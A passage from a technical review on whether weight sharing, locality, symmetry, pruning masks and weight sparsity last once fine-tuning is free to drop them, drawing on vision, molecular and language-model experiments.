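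Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, can move the weights further than reinforcement learning does. *Sparse but Critical* found substantially larger changes, but *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that the two methods produced total changes of similar size in variants of Qwen3-14B. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), fine-tuning for 32 passes through a set of mathematics examples moved the weights far more than two passes did, and moved a small share of them especially far. Reinforcement learning afterwards moved them much less, so it was unlikely to undo the damage from the longer fine-tuning.

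Studies disagree more sharply about how many weights change. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning typically leaves at least 70% of weights within 0.00001 of their starting values. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* reports that about 98% of weights change, regardless of the method.

Much of this may come from thresholds and rounding. For a weight of 0.02, a change of 0.1% is 0.00002, only twice the first study's threshold. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase such a change when the program stores the weight. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that in supervised runs that kept 32-bit copies of the weights, at most about one attention or feedforward weight in 100,000 stayed exactly the same.

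Small movements also preserve properties such as scale. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that the singular values of attention matrices, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, were almost identical before and after both kinds of fine-tuning. This is expected, because no singular value can change by more than the size of the update. The models' internal features seem to last too. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that fine-tuned models shared most of their features with the original, which is consistent with lazy training but doesn't prove it.

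These numbers make distance from the constraint subspace a weak test of whether a released constraint survives. If a matrix satisfies the constraint exactly before fine-tuning, it can't end up further from the subspace than it has moved. A model whose weights move by 0.1% will therefore seem to keep almost any structure it started with, even if the update is unrelated to that structure.

A more informative measure is the share of the update that lies outside the subspace. Suppose two tied weights change by 0.003 and 0.001. This update is the sum of (0.002, 0.002), which keeps the weights equal, and (0.001, −0.001), which separates them. The separating part is about 45% as long as the whole update. For an update in a random direction, the typical share is about 71%, so this update preserves the tie somewhat better than chance, regardless of how small it is compared with the weights.

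## Do locality and weight sharing last once a vision network is free to drop them?

Training on ordinary photographs does little to preserve locality and weight sharing in a convolution once its weights are free to change. The theory guarantees weight sharing only when training includes every shifted copy of each image, and even then it doesn't guarantee locality. Both properties seemed to last in the experiment that started this line of research, but the weights moved only a short distance. A later model that could lose locality more easily did lose it in many of its layers.

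### A convolution rewritten as a fully connected network

d'Ascoli and colleagues began with a small network of three convolutional layers, each with 64 channels, and one fully connected layer. They trained it for 150 passes through CIFAR-10 and saved copies of the weights along the way. They then rewrote each saved copy as a fully connected network, turning every filter into a matrix of repeated weights and zeros like the one shown earlier. The rewritten network computed exactly the same function, but every entry in the matrix could now change. Each rewritten network trained for another 100 passes on the same images. For comparison, a fully connected network of the same size trained for 100 passes from ordinary random weights.

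| Network | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| Convolutional throughout | about 72% |
| Released after about 20 passes | higher than the convolutional network |
| Released before any training | about 62.5% |
| Fully connected from the start | 55% or 57.5% |

The paper gives 55% for the last network in its description of the method and 57.5% in its results. Either way, the network released before training scored at least 5 points higher. Its filters contained only random numbers at release, so the advantage came from the pattern of zeros and repeats.

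No released network fell back towards the fully connected level. Test accuracy rose after release at every release time, although networks released late had little room to improve and ended level with the convolutional one. Release worked best near pass 20, when the loss surface around the convolutional network was steepest and most sharply curved. Steepness and curvature both fell about tenfold after release, and d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that the extra freedom led the weights into a wider basin. Accuracy followed the same pattern with Adam, and with a larger network, AlexNet, on CIFAR-100.

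The weights also stayed close to their original structure. Weights outside the local filters never made up more than 8% of the length of the full weight vector, compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. Networks released earlier moved further from that structure. The evidence for weight sharing is pictures of first-layer weights, in which the filters hardly changed after release.

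### How far could the weights have moved?

The contrast between 8% and 97% comes mostly from the networks' starting weights. An ordinary fully connected network starts with random weights of similar size everywhere, and far more of them lie outside the local filters than inside. Its ratio should therefore be close to 97% before training, while a released network's ratio starts at zero. Pictures of the ordinary network's weights support this explanation, because they look much the same before and after training, and the learned changes are visible only when one picture is subtracted from the other. Neither kind of network seems to have moved far from its starting weights.

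The training settings after release also made small weight changes more likely. The learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01, so the 100 passes, in batches of 250 images, covered 200 time units, compared with 3,000 for the full convolutional run. The training used no weight decay to shrink the starting weights, and the optimiser was plain SGD, which Das and colleagues found could leave a network strongly dependent on its starting scale.

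Untying the weights slows the filters even more. In the five-pixel example, suppose the slopes for the three copies of *a* are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. While the copies are tied, the program adds the slopes, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves *a* by 0.06. Once untied, the copies move by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, an average of 0.02. With 1,000 copies, the average movement would be a thousandth of the tied movement, even without the cut in the learning rate. Copies that barely move can't grow far apart, so they will still look shared.

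d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear which learning rate would make the comparison fair. Their test with Adam is a partial answer, because the size of Adam's steps depends much less on the size of the slopes.

Still, the short distance the weights moved can't be the whole explanation. The network released before training had to learn the entire task afterwards, and its weights stayed within the 8% limit even as its training loss fell to zero. A large network can fit its training images through many tiny weight changes, as in the lazy training described earlier. Most likely, the network stayed near the convolutional subspace because it could fit the images without moving far, not because anything pulled it back.

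A useful control would be a fully connected network that starts with the same number of nonzero weights in scrambled positions. If its weights also stayed mostly within their starting pattern, the original result would be evidence about starting weights at zero in general, not about locality.

The small weights outside the filters had a large effect on what the networks computed. Removing these weights after training lowered accuracy considerably in networks released early, although the weights were useless on their own. In networks released partway through training, they formed recognisable silhouettes from the training images. These networks combined sliding filters with templates tied to one place in the picture, which a convolution rules out. A network can therefore gain a new kind of computation while staying within 8% of locality.

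d'Ascoli and colleagues also propose a critical distance from the convolutional subspace, beyond which accuracy falls to the fully connected level. The evidence for a threshold is thin. In the main experiment, no network ended between 8% and 97%, and the networks that moved furthest had also had the least convolutional training. There is better evidence that good solutions surround the subspace. When d'Ascoli and colleagues blended the weights of the convolutional network with those of a released one, some blends had higher test accuracy than either.

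### Attention layers that start as convolutions

d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, gave a network a much easier way to leave locality. ConViT is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses attention to let each patch collect information from the others. Each layer has several attention "heads" that do this in parallel. Ordinary attention depends on what the patches contain, but most ConViT layers mix it with attention that depends only on where they are:

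attention = (1 − s) × content attention + s × position attention

Here s = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is a single number learned for each head, called its gate. At the start, each head's position attention focuses on one neighbouring patch, so nine heads together can imitate a 3×3 filter. The gates start at g = 1, which makes s about 0.73, so the layers are only roughly convolutional even before training.

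Ten of ConViT's twelve layers had these gates. The model trained for 300 passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. D'Ascoli and colleagues measured locality as the average distance, in patches, over which each head attended. In the version with nine heads, this distance grew in all ten layers. It grew most in the first layer and the last few, while the second layer stayed especially local. In layers 6 to 10, the average s fell to about zero, so these layers made almost no use of position. Some heads in layers 1 to 5 kept a high s. The smallest model used position only up to layer 4, and the largest up to layer 6.

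ConViT still ended up more local than DeiT, a similar transformer without the convolutional start, so the starting weights had some lasting effect. But DeiT also became more local during its first few passes through the training data, and its lower layers stayed that way. Training would therefore probably have produced some of the locality in ConViT's early layers even without the convolutional start.

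The gates help explain why ConViT moved so much further than the rewritten convolutions. Changing one number, g, from 1 to −5 cuts the share of attention based on position from 73% to 0.7%. A rewritten convolution has no such gate, so a neuron can use the whole image only if many separate weights grow. ConViT also trained for longer and on far more images.

A head can also stay local because its gate changes too slowly during training. The slope of s with respect to g is about 0.2 when g = 1, but only 0.00005 when g = 10, so a gate that started at 10 would hardly change at first, even if leaving locality would help. d'Ascoli and colleagues started g at 1 to avoid this problem. They had also tried initializing the heads as convolutions without gates, which helped early in training but hurt later, because the position scores were so strong that content had little effect.

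Convolutional initialization helped even though many layers moved away from it during training. In a slightly larger model, it raised accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2% with all the training images, and from 56.9% to 59.7% with a tenth of them.

### What happens to invariances during fine-tuning

These experiments measured weights and attention, while Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, studied what the layers respond to. They define an invariance of a layer as a change to an image that leaves the layer's response nearly the same. To find one, they start with an image and search for a different input that produces almost the same response in a layer of the pretrained model. They then show both inputs to the fine-tuned model. The invariance has survived if the same layer's responses to the two inputs are still nearly the same. Each measurement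 used 500 images.

The main tests used a 12-layer transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When the new task was also classification, the first layers lost about as much of their invariance as the later ones, and the middle layers lost the least. Yet a standard comparison of the pretrained and fine-tuned models' responses to ordinary images showed almost no change in the early layers. Two models can therefore respond similarly to ordinary photographs but differ in which changes to an image affect their responses.

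Some invariances that seemed to disappear during fine-tuning had moved to another layer. The invariances of pretrained layers 6 to 12 matched those of layers 4 to 8 in the fine-tuned classifier more closely than those of their original layers. Merlin and colleagues suggest that this shift frees later layers for the new task. Fine-tuning the model to reconstruct images, which needs more local detail, also moved some invariances from the first two layers to deeper ones.

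In the later layers, the losses peaked early in fine-tuning and then partly reversed, while accuracy on ordinary test images kept rising. A single measurement can therefore overstate or understate the eventual loss, depending on its timing.

These invariances came from pretraining, not the architecture, and can include invariance to changes that mean nothing to a person. The results show that fine-tuning can alter invariance in layers that look unchanged on other measures, but they don't show whether a model still treats a shifted or mirrored photograph correctly.

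### Invariance that fails on new data

A network that loses its built-in symmetry once its weights are freed may learn a replacement from the training data. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) tested how good such a replacement is. They trained small five-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. One network had tied weights that made its output exactly invariant to these rotations. Another had free weights and learned from randomly turned images. A third was trained like the second, but with a penalty on any change in its raw output scores when an image was turned.

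| Network | Accuracy | Change in raw scores | Similarity of the pixels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied weights | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Turned images only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Turned images and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The last column compares the parts of an image that most affected the answer in each orientation, after turning those parts upright. A score of 1 means the network used the same parts every time. The network trained only on turned images was almost as accurate as the tied one, but it recognised digits using largely different features in each of the four orientations.

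This difference mattered when Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing that the networks had never seen. The invariance learned from rotated images deteriorated with even a little blending. The tied network stayed invariant, and the one trained with the penalty stayed almost invariant.

The penalty lowers accuracy because it makes the network less sensitive to its inputs. In the earlier mirror example, evening out the weights from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.7) slightly shortens the weight vector. Moskalev and colleagues prove that, in linear networks, minimising the penalty never increases the network's greatest sensitivity to its inputs. In their trained networks, the penalty reduced sensitivity to every kind of change, including changes that help to tell digits apart.

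All these networks started from ordinary random weights, so the experiment doesn't show what a released network would do. It might keep its shared features instead of learning separate ones. But the results mean that testing on familiar images can't show which of these happened. The network needs to be tested after release on transformed images from outside the fine-tuning data.

### Molecular models without built-in rotation symmetry

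Chemistry offers the best evidence on learned symmetry at a larger scale. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms in the same way. Many models have this rule built into their layers, but several recent ones learn it from randomly rotated examples.

The three models that Shen and colleagues studied learned the symmetry quickly, partly because the symmetry part of the loss has much more even curvature than the rest, which makes gradient descent far more efficient. In EScAIP, a force-prediction model, the ratio of steepest to shallowest curvature was about 1,000 times smaller for the symmetry part than for the rest of the loss.

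The symmetry did not keep improving at the same pace. In VoxMol, which represents molecules as three-dimensional pixels, the equivariance error's share of the loss fell from 80% to about 2%, then rose to between 5% and 10% as the rest of the loss fell faster. In Proteína, which generates protein structures, the share was still about 6% at the worst noise level after a million steps. When EScAIP trained on only 500 or 5,000 molecules, the equivariance error itself kept rising after its initial fall. The same may happen in fine-tuning, which often uses small data sets.

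The models also differ in how much symmetry they have to learn. EScAIP's internal features don't change under rotation by design, and only its final layer can break the symmetry. VoxMol has no such constraint, and its internal features never became symmetric. Rotating a molecule changed them about as much as replacing it with a different molecule, although the output was nearly correct. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) found that VoxMol learned a good approximation of the symmetry even without rotated training examples, apparently from the task and the other molecules.

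In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied PET, a transformer that predicts energies and forces for atoms. After 2,000 passes through the data, PET's equivariance error was typically 10% as large as its total error for energy and 31% for forces. These percentages look worse than those of Shen and colleagues partly because they compare the errors themselves instead of their squares. Squaring 31% gives about 10%, close to the upper figure for VoxMol.

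PET learned the symmetry of forces abruptly. For about 20 passes, its force outputs behaved mostly like plain numbers that ignore rotation, and then they began to turn with the molecule. On a harder target with very fine angular detail, PET learned nothing and predicted zero. Its equivariance error fell because zero is the same in every orientation. Equivariance error therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy. PET was able to learn the harder target once it was given more detailed angular information about neighbouring atoms.

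Better symmetry doesn't always require retraining the whole network. Domina and colleagues recalculated some of PET's final-layer weights with a penalty on equivariance error. This could halve the equivariance error for stress, one of the model's outputs, while raising the prediction error by less than 1%. Adding more rotated data would be an inefficient alternative because, according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the error from random rotations falls only with the square root of the number of copies. A tenfold reduction therefore takes a hundred times as many copies.

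Rotation symmetry can also be scored on an absolute scale. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, examined 64 pretrained models of atomic energies and forces. One of their tests rotates a small cluster of atoms and checks whether the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with the cluster. Models with built-in symmetry make only rounding errors, while models that learned the symmetry from rotated examples make larger ones. The score is e^(−d/c), where d is the error and c is a chosen tolerance. An error equal to the tolerance scores 0.37, and one eight times as large scores 0.0003, so a model that scores near zero is well outside the tolerance but may still have learned some symmetry.

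Ordinary test errors can miss damage done by fine-tuning. Hänseroth and Dreßler also found a fine-tuned model whose test errors had improved even though its energy surface had become so much worse that simulations of moving atoms failed. That example concerns the surface's overall quality, not specifically the loss of a symmetry constraint.

### Loosening a constraint and then restoring it

Built-in symmetry is more reliable, but it can make training harder. Some methods therefore allow a network to break the symmetry for a while and restore it before training ends. Pertigkiozoglou, Chatzipantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation*, add a free part to each symmetric layer and gradually remove it:

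layer output = symmetric part + γ × free part

At γ = 0, the layer is exactly equivariant again. The difficulty is deciding how fast to reduce γ. Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, let the training process decide. Each layer has its own γ, which starts at 1, and its own pressure p, which starts at 0. With J for the loss on the task, every step makes three updates from the old values:

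new weights = weights − η × slope of J for the weights
new γ = γ − η × (slope of J for γ + p)
new p = p + κ × γ

The learning rates are η and κ. While γ is positive, p grows and pushes γ down harder. If γ becomes negative, p falls. Suppose η and κ are both 0.1 and the loss doesn't depend on γ. After one step, γ is still 1 and p is 0.1. After two steps, γ is 0.99 and p is 0.2, and after three, γ is 0.97 and p is about 0.3.

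The final pressure can indicate whether the constraint would last once the network is free to drop it. If the loss is ½γ², the task itself favours symmetry, so both γ and p settle at zero and removing the pressure changes nothing. If the loss is ½(γ − 0.5)², γ still settles at zero, but only because a pressure of 0.5 holds it there. Without that pressure, γ would immediately start to grow. A pressure of zero is weaker evidence than a nonzero one, because it doesn't show whether small departures from symmetry would grow later.

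In practice, γ may not reach exactly zero, so the free parts are deleted at the end. Manolache and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can change the output. If the network has ten layers that don't amplify differences, the free parts' outputs are no larger than their inputs, and every γ is at most 0.001, the output changes by at most about 1% of the input's size. If each layer can double differences, the limit is about 500 times higher, which is too high to be useful.

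The restored networks often did better than those that stayed symmetric throughout. In a test on simulated particles, the squared error of a standard equivariant network fell from 0.0056 to 0.0038, compared with 0.0049 for the earlier method of Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues. With 5,000 training examples, the new method matched ordinary training with 9,000. Accuracy on three-dimensional shapes rose from 82.2% to 84.0%, and γ reached zero there within the first third of training.

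On recordings of people running, the values of γ instead kept oscillating around zero. Restoring exact symmetry left the error at 0.353, the same as with ordinary training, while keeping the unconstrained parts lowered it to 0.326. A version that let each layer keep some asymmetry, with more allowed where the pressure was higher, reduced it to 0.238. Gravity makes up and down different for runners, so full rotation symmetry may be the wrong constraint for this task.

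Later methods try to reduce the computation or tuning required. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) learns from the data how much freedom each layer should have. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* adds one signal to the input instead of adding an unconstrained part to every layer. The signal might be an arrow that stays fixed when the object turns, and it fades out during training. It lets the network tell orientations apart, but the network becomes exactly equivariant once the signal reaches zero. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) leaves the architecture unconstrained and encourages symmetry with an adjustable penalty, so its final model is only approximately symmetric.

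It is still unclear why temporary freedom helps. It may let training escape poor minima, since Xie and Smidt found that a poor minimum under the constraint can become a saddle once the weights are free. The convolution experiment reversed the order by starting with the constraint, and removing it partway through training also improved accuracy.

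## Do removed connections stay removed?

Removed connections usually come back once training is free to change them. Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero, often the smallest ones, and holding them there with a mask. Designers who want separate modules do the same to the connections between two groups of neurons. In both cases, removing the mask releases the constraint. The connections that stay removed are mainly those set to zero together, as when a neuron has lost all its connections.

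### The slope at a zeroed weight

Take one linear neuron with output f = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and error e = f − y, where y is the correct output. With half the mean squared error as the loss,

slope for wⱼ = average of e × xⱼ

This formula is the same for a weight of zero as for any other weight. If the inputs have mean zero, the slope is zero only when xⱼ is uncorrelated with the error.

The earlier two-weight example had uncorrelated inputs, which real networks rarely have. Suppose instead that two inputs of variance one have a correlation of 0.5, the correct output is x₁ + 0.8x₂, and a mask holds w₂ at zero. Training under the mask takes w₁ to 1.4, because x₁ partly predicts x₂. The remaining error is 0.4x₁ − 0.8x₂, and its average product with x₂ is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.6. So w₂ starts to grow when the mask is lifted, even though training under the mask had converged.

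A removed connection can return temporarily even when it is useless. Suppose the correct output is x₁, and training starts from w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0. The slope of the loss for w₂ is −0.25, because x₂ is correlated with x₁ and w₁ is still too small. Under gradient flow, w₂ rises to about 0.10, then falls back towards zero as w₁ approaches 1, so the connection is still present if fine-tuning stops early.

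For a connection between modules, xⱼ is the activity of a neuron in one module, and the error signal reaching a neuron in the other module replaces e. The connection stays at zero only if that activity and the error signal are uncorrelated. This is hard to guarantee even for modules with unrelated tasks, since the brightness of a photograph, for example, can affect both.

### One step fills the matrix

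In a linear layer, a single example gives each weight a slope equal to the error at its output times the value at its input. Here is a layer with two modules, each with two inputs and two outputs:

```
0.5   0.5   0     0
0.5  -0.5   0     0
0     0     0.5   0.5
0     0     0.5  -0.5
```

If the input is (1, 2, −1, 1), the errors are (1, −1, 2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.01, one step without the mask gives:

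```
 0.49   0.48   0.01  -0.01
 0.51  -0.48  -0.01   0.01
-0.02  -0.04   0.52   0.48
-0.01  -0.02   0.51  -0.51
```

None of the eight weights outside the modules is still zero, but together they have only 3.8% of the length of the full weight vector. They would have 71% if all sixteen weights were the same size.

Which of these measures matters depends on why the weights were set to zero. A program can save memory and time by skipping exact zeros, but a weight of 0.01 takes as much computation as a weight of 0.5, so this benefit disappears at the first fine-tuning step. If the purpose was to keep two modules separate, they may still be nearly independent while the new weights are small, but many small weights can add up to a large effect, as in lazy training.

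Adam fills the matrix more evenly, because its first step moves every weight with a nonzero slope by about the learning rate. Weight decay shrinks the new weights but seldom makes them exactly zero. An engineer could restore the pattern by deleting weights below some threshold, but this can hurt performance, as it did when d'Ascoli and colleagues deleted the small weights outside the filters in their released convolutions.

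### Lifting the mask on purpose

Engineers have used this regrowth to improve networks. In *DSD* (dense-sparse-dense), Han, Mao and colleagues (2016) trained a network normally, pruned its smallest weights, and retrained the rest while holding the pruned ones at zero. They then trained all the weights together, with the pruned ones starting from zero. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs for which each network's top prediction was wrong. The DSD networks had 30% of the weights pruned in every layer except the first, and the control networks trained for longer without pruning.

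| Network | Before pruning | Under the mask | After release | Unpruned control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 31.1% | 30.6% | 30.0% | 30.2% |
| VGG-16 | 31.5% | 28.2% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.4% | 30.2% | 29.2% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 23.6% | 22.9% | 23.6% |

Release lowered the error of every network by between 0.6 and 1 percentage point. The comparison with the controls is less reliable because their listed learning rates were ten to a hundred times lower than those used after release, which may have limited how much they could improve. In a speech recogniser, lifting a 50% mask reduced the word error rate from 33.0% to 32.2% on one test set but left it at 27.9% on another.

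In a GoogLeNet layer, the distribution of the surviving weights hardly changed after release, while the pruned weights spread out around zero. This matches the small matrix above. The surviving connections still held most of the weight, but the network was no longer sparse.

Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPDF*, applied the idea to language models. They masked a random 50% or 75% of the weights throughout pretraining to reduce compute, then removed the mask for fine-tuning. With 75% masked, a model with 125 million weights scored 1.48 BLEU points below its dense counterpart at describing data in words if the mask stayed on during fine-tuning, and 0.78 points below if it was removed. BLEU measures overlap with reference texts on a scale from 0 to 100.

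Fine-tuning also rotated some of the sparse models' matrices further from their pretrained direction than those of dense models. A matrix always rotates when its zeroed weights become nonzero, because that change is at right angles to the pretrained matrix. But changes to the surviving weights can rotate it too, so these angles don't show how much of the change came from restored connections.

### Adapters that overwrite the zeros

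A pruned model can lose its zeros even if fine-tuning never changes the pruned matrix. LoRA, introduced earlier, freezes a matrix W and trains a correction BA. Afterwards engineers usually merge the two by adding BA to W, so that the finished model runs as fast as the original. Suppose W is a pruned matrix with 2 and 3 on its diagonal, B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (0.1, 0.2):

```
W           BA           W + BA
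2  0        0.1  0.2     2.1  0.2
0  3        0.2  0.4     0.2  3.4
```

In a rank-1 LoRA adapter, each entry of the update BA is one number from B times one number from A, so an entry can be zero only if its whole row or column is zero. Adapters usually have a somewhat higher rank, but nothing in ordinary LoRA training makes BA match a scattered pattern of zeros.

Keeping the adapter separate preserves W, but *LoRAPrune* (2023) reports that doing so increases running time by nearly 54%, which cancels much of the benefit of pruning.

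Another option is to delete the forbidden entries of BA just before merging, but this changes the model's outputs because training had used those entries. In the example, deleting them leaves 2.1 and 3.4 on the diagonal, so for the input (1, 1) the merged model gives 2.1 and 3.4, while the trained model gave 2.3 and 3.6. In *PERP*, Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in language models with half their weights pruned. Average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 50.9% to 47.4% for OPT-13B, but only from 56.1% to 56.0% for LLaMA-2-7B.

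Their two alternatives keep the removed weights at zero during training. MaskLoRA applies the mask to BA every time the model runs, so the correction is zero wherever a connection was removed. ScaleLoRA multiplies each entry of W by the matching entry of BA instead of adding it, so entries of W that are zero stay zero. On OPT-13B, MaskLoRA scored 49.7% and ScaleLoRA scored 50.5%, and both adapters merge without loss. *LoRS* (2025) also adapts LoRA so that a sparse model stays sparse after merging.

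Zimmer and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can repair most of the damage from pruning without changing the pruned matrices. Pruning half of OPT-2.7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.5 to 265. Retraining only the biases, 0.03% of the model's weights, brought it down to 16.6, compared with 15.6 when all the surviving weights were retrained. In all these methods the zeros last because the training procedure can't change them, so these results are not evidence that zeros survive unconstrained fine-tuning after a model is released.

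### Zeros that hold each other in place

Some pruned weights stay at zero even when training is free to change every weight. As described earlier, with most activation functions a neuron stays dead if its bias and all its weights are zero. Whole neurons pruned this way therefore stay dead during further training, even after the pruning mask is removed. Pruned connections between two working modules can return, because the neurons at both ends are active.

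A ReLU neuron can also be dead with nonzero weights. If its weighted sum is negative for every training example, it always outputs zero and all its slopes are zero. This protection depends on the data, because a fine-tuning example that makes the sum positive can make the neuron active again.

In *On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning*, Zilly, Achille and colleagues (2021) studied zero weights that keep each other's slopes at zero. They call weights mutually frozen if the network uses them only as a product and all of them are zero, like the factors p and q in the earlier example. A linear neuron has no such products, so its zeros move easily.

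Groups of three weights occur in image classifiers, where a signal passes through a filter, a batch-normalisation scale and a filter in the next layer. Suppose all three weights equal a small number θ, and raising their product would reduce the loss at a rate of 1. Training pushes each weight up at the rate θ², while weight decay of strength λ pulls it down at the rate λθ, so the weights shrink whenever θ is below λ. With λ = 0.001, three weights of 0.0005 shrink towards zero, even though increasing them would reduce the loss. For a pair of weights, the push is θ instead of θ², so with the same λ the pair grows from any positive size.

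Zilly and colleagues tested the difference by setting many of an image classifier's starting weights to zero and then training it normally on CIFAR-10. At 98% zeros, the results depended on how the zeros were arranged:

| Arrangement of zeros | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| No filter entirely zero | 92.1% |
| Scattered at random, so some pairs freeze | 67.0% |
| Matching filters and scales, so triples freeze | 14.0% |

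Guessing would score 10%. In the first arrangement, a small fixed pattern added to every filter kept any from being completely zero. The network then trained as well from 98% zeros as from 50%, so isolated zeros did not hinder training. The last two results varied widely across the three runs.

Frozen groups, the zeros that best survive unconstrained training, also form during ordinary training when weight decay is strong enough. They can make later training harder, so an engineer may want to remove them. Zilly and colleagues "reset" trained networks before moving them to a new task, by adding a small constant pattern and a little noise to the filters. This raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.2% when a network moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. The gain was usually smaller for networks pretrained on ImageNet, and resetting helped only when there was enough new data.

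### Does reinforcement learning leave most weights alone?

Reinforcement learning seemed to change few weights, so it might also leave most removed connections at zero. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. They point out that changing few weights doesn't make a model sparse, since most of the unchanged weights are not zero.

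They attribute the pattern mainly to training on text similar to what the model already produces, which requires only small changes in behaviour. They also retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value from that run.

Others attribute the sparsity to the rounding of low-precision numbers, mentioned earlier. *RL's Razor* (2025) repeated reinforcement learning with 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16. Performance was identical, but the sparsity disappeared. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report that about 99% of weights have a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% have the same bfloat16 value afterwards. An update smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size doesn't change its rounded value, and a typical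 Adam step in these runs is only about 0.000003. *AuroraRL* (2026) found similar sparsity in another model, where one update changed 1.12% of the bfloat16 weights.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that precision can't fully explain why weights appear unchanged, because many training programs keep a 32-bit copy of each weight, in which small steps accumulate until the rounded value changes. Using a test suited to bfloat16, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Separate runs from the same model also tended to change the same weights. In one attention matrix the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model steers larger updates to certain weights and that rounding hides the smaller updates to others. When they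 raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

The optimiser also affects how many weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced AdamW with plain SGD and found that only 0.02% to 0.46% of weights changed, with similar accuracy. AdamW changed roughly 8% to 13% in the same kind of experiment. Adam enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients, while SGD leaves those steps so small that rounding erases them.

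In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) explain why some slopes are so small. They prove that a weight's average slope is at most √F times a factor set by the training signal, where F is the weight's Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's own answers are to that weight. When they trained only the 0.1% of weights that had the highest F before training, they got 85% of the improvement that full training gave on a mathematics test, far more than they got from training a random 0.1%.

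These findings are compatible because the training data, the pretrained model and the optimiser determine how small most updates are, while rounding determines which of them are visible. The 32-bit result is strong evidence that rounding explains most of the untouched weights, although useful learning can still be concentrated in a small share of the weights.

Rounding does little to keep removed connections at zero, because the rounding threshold is proportional to the size of the weight and almost vanishes at zero. An update of 0.000003 is rounded away when added to a weight of 0.02, but it makes a zeroed weight nonzero. Some removed connections could still stay very small if they have low Fisher information, which depends on how much changing a connection would affect the model's output, not on the connection's current size. All these experiments started from dense models, so they don't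 directly test whether removed connections stay removed.

### Sparse models built to be read

The return of small weights matters most for models whose zeros are meant to make them understandable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. For each task, they then looked for the smallest circuit of neurons and connections that could do it. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit that chooses the right quotation mark to close a string needs only nine connections.

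After every AdamW step, the program set all but the largest weights in each matrix back to zero. The gradients and the optimiser's running averages stayed dense, so each step could change any weight, including those at zero. Without this reset, a single step would give almost every neuron many new connections.

The new connections might be too weak to matter at first, and a researcher might still find the old circuit by ignoring them. Or fine-tuning might build new behaviour out of thousands of small weights that nobody can trace. No published study appears to have tested which happens when such a model undergoes dense fine-tuning. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examines a different question, whether individual weights can be understood across all the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that even with the constraint in force,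 it is still difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could lift the constraint, fine-tune the model on new code and search again for the smallest circuit for each original task. Circuits near their original size would suggest that the model was still readable, while circuits sixteen times larger would be as large as those in an ordinary dense model.

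## If the structure stays in place, does its purpose survive?

Enforcing a constraint throughout training guarantees that the structure remains, but not that it still serves its purpose. Gradient descent adjusts everything the constraint leaves free, and some of those adjustments can lower the loss while defeating that purpose.

### Two modules that need to share one bit

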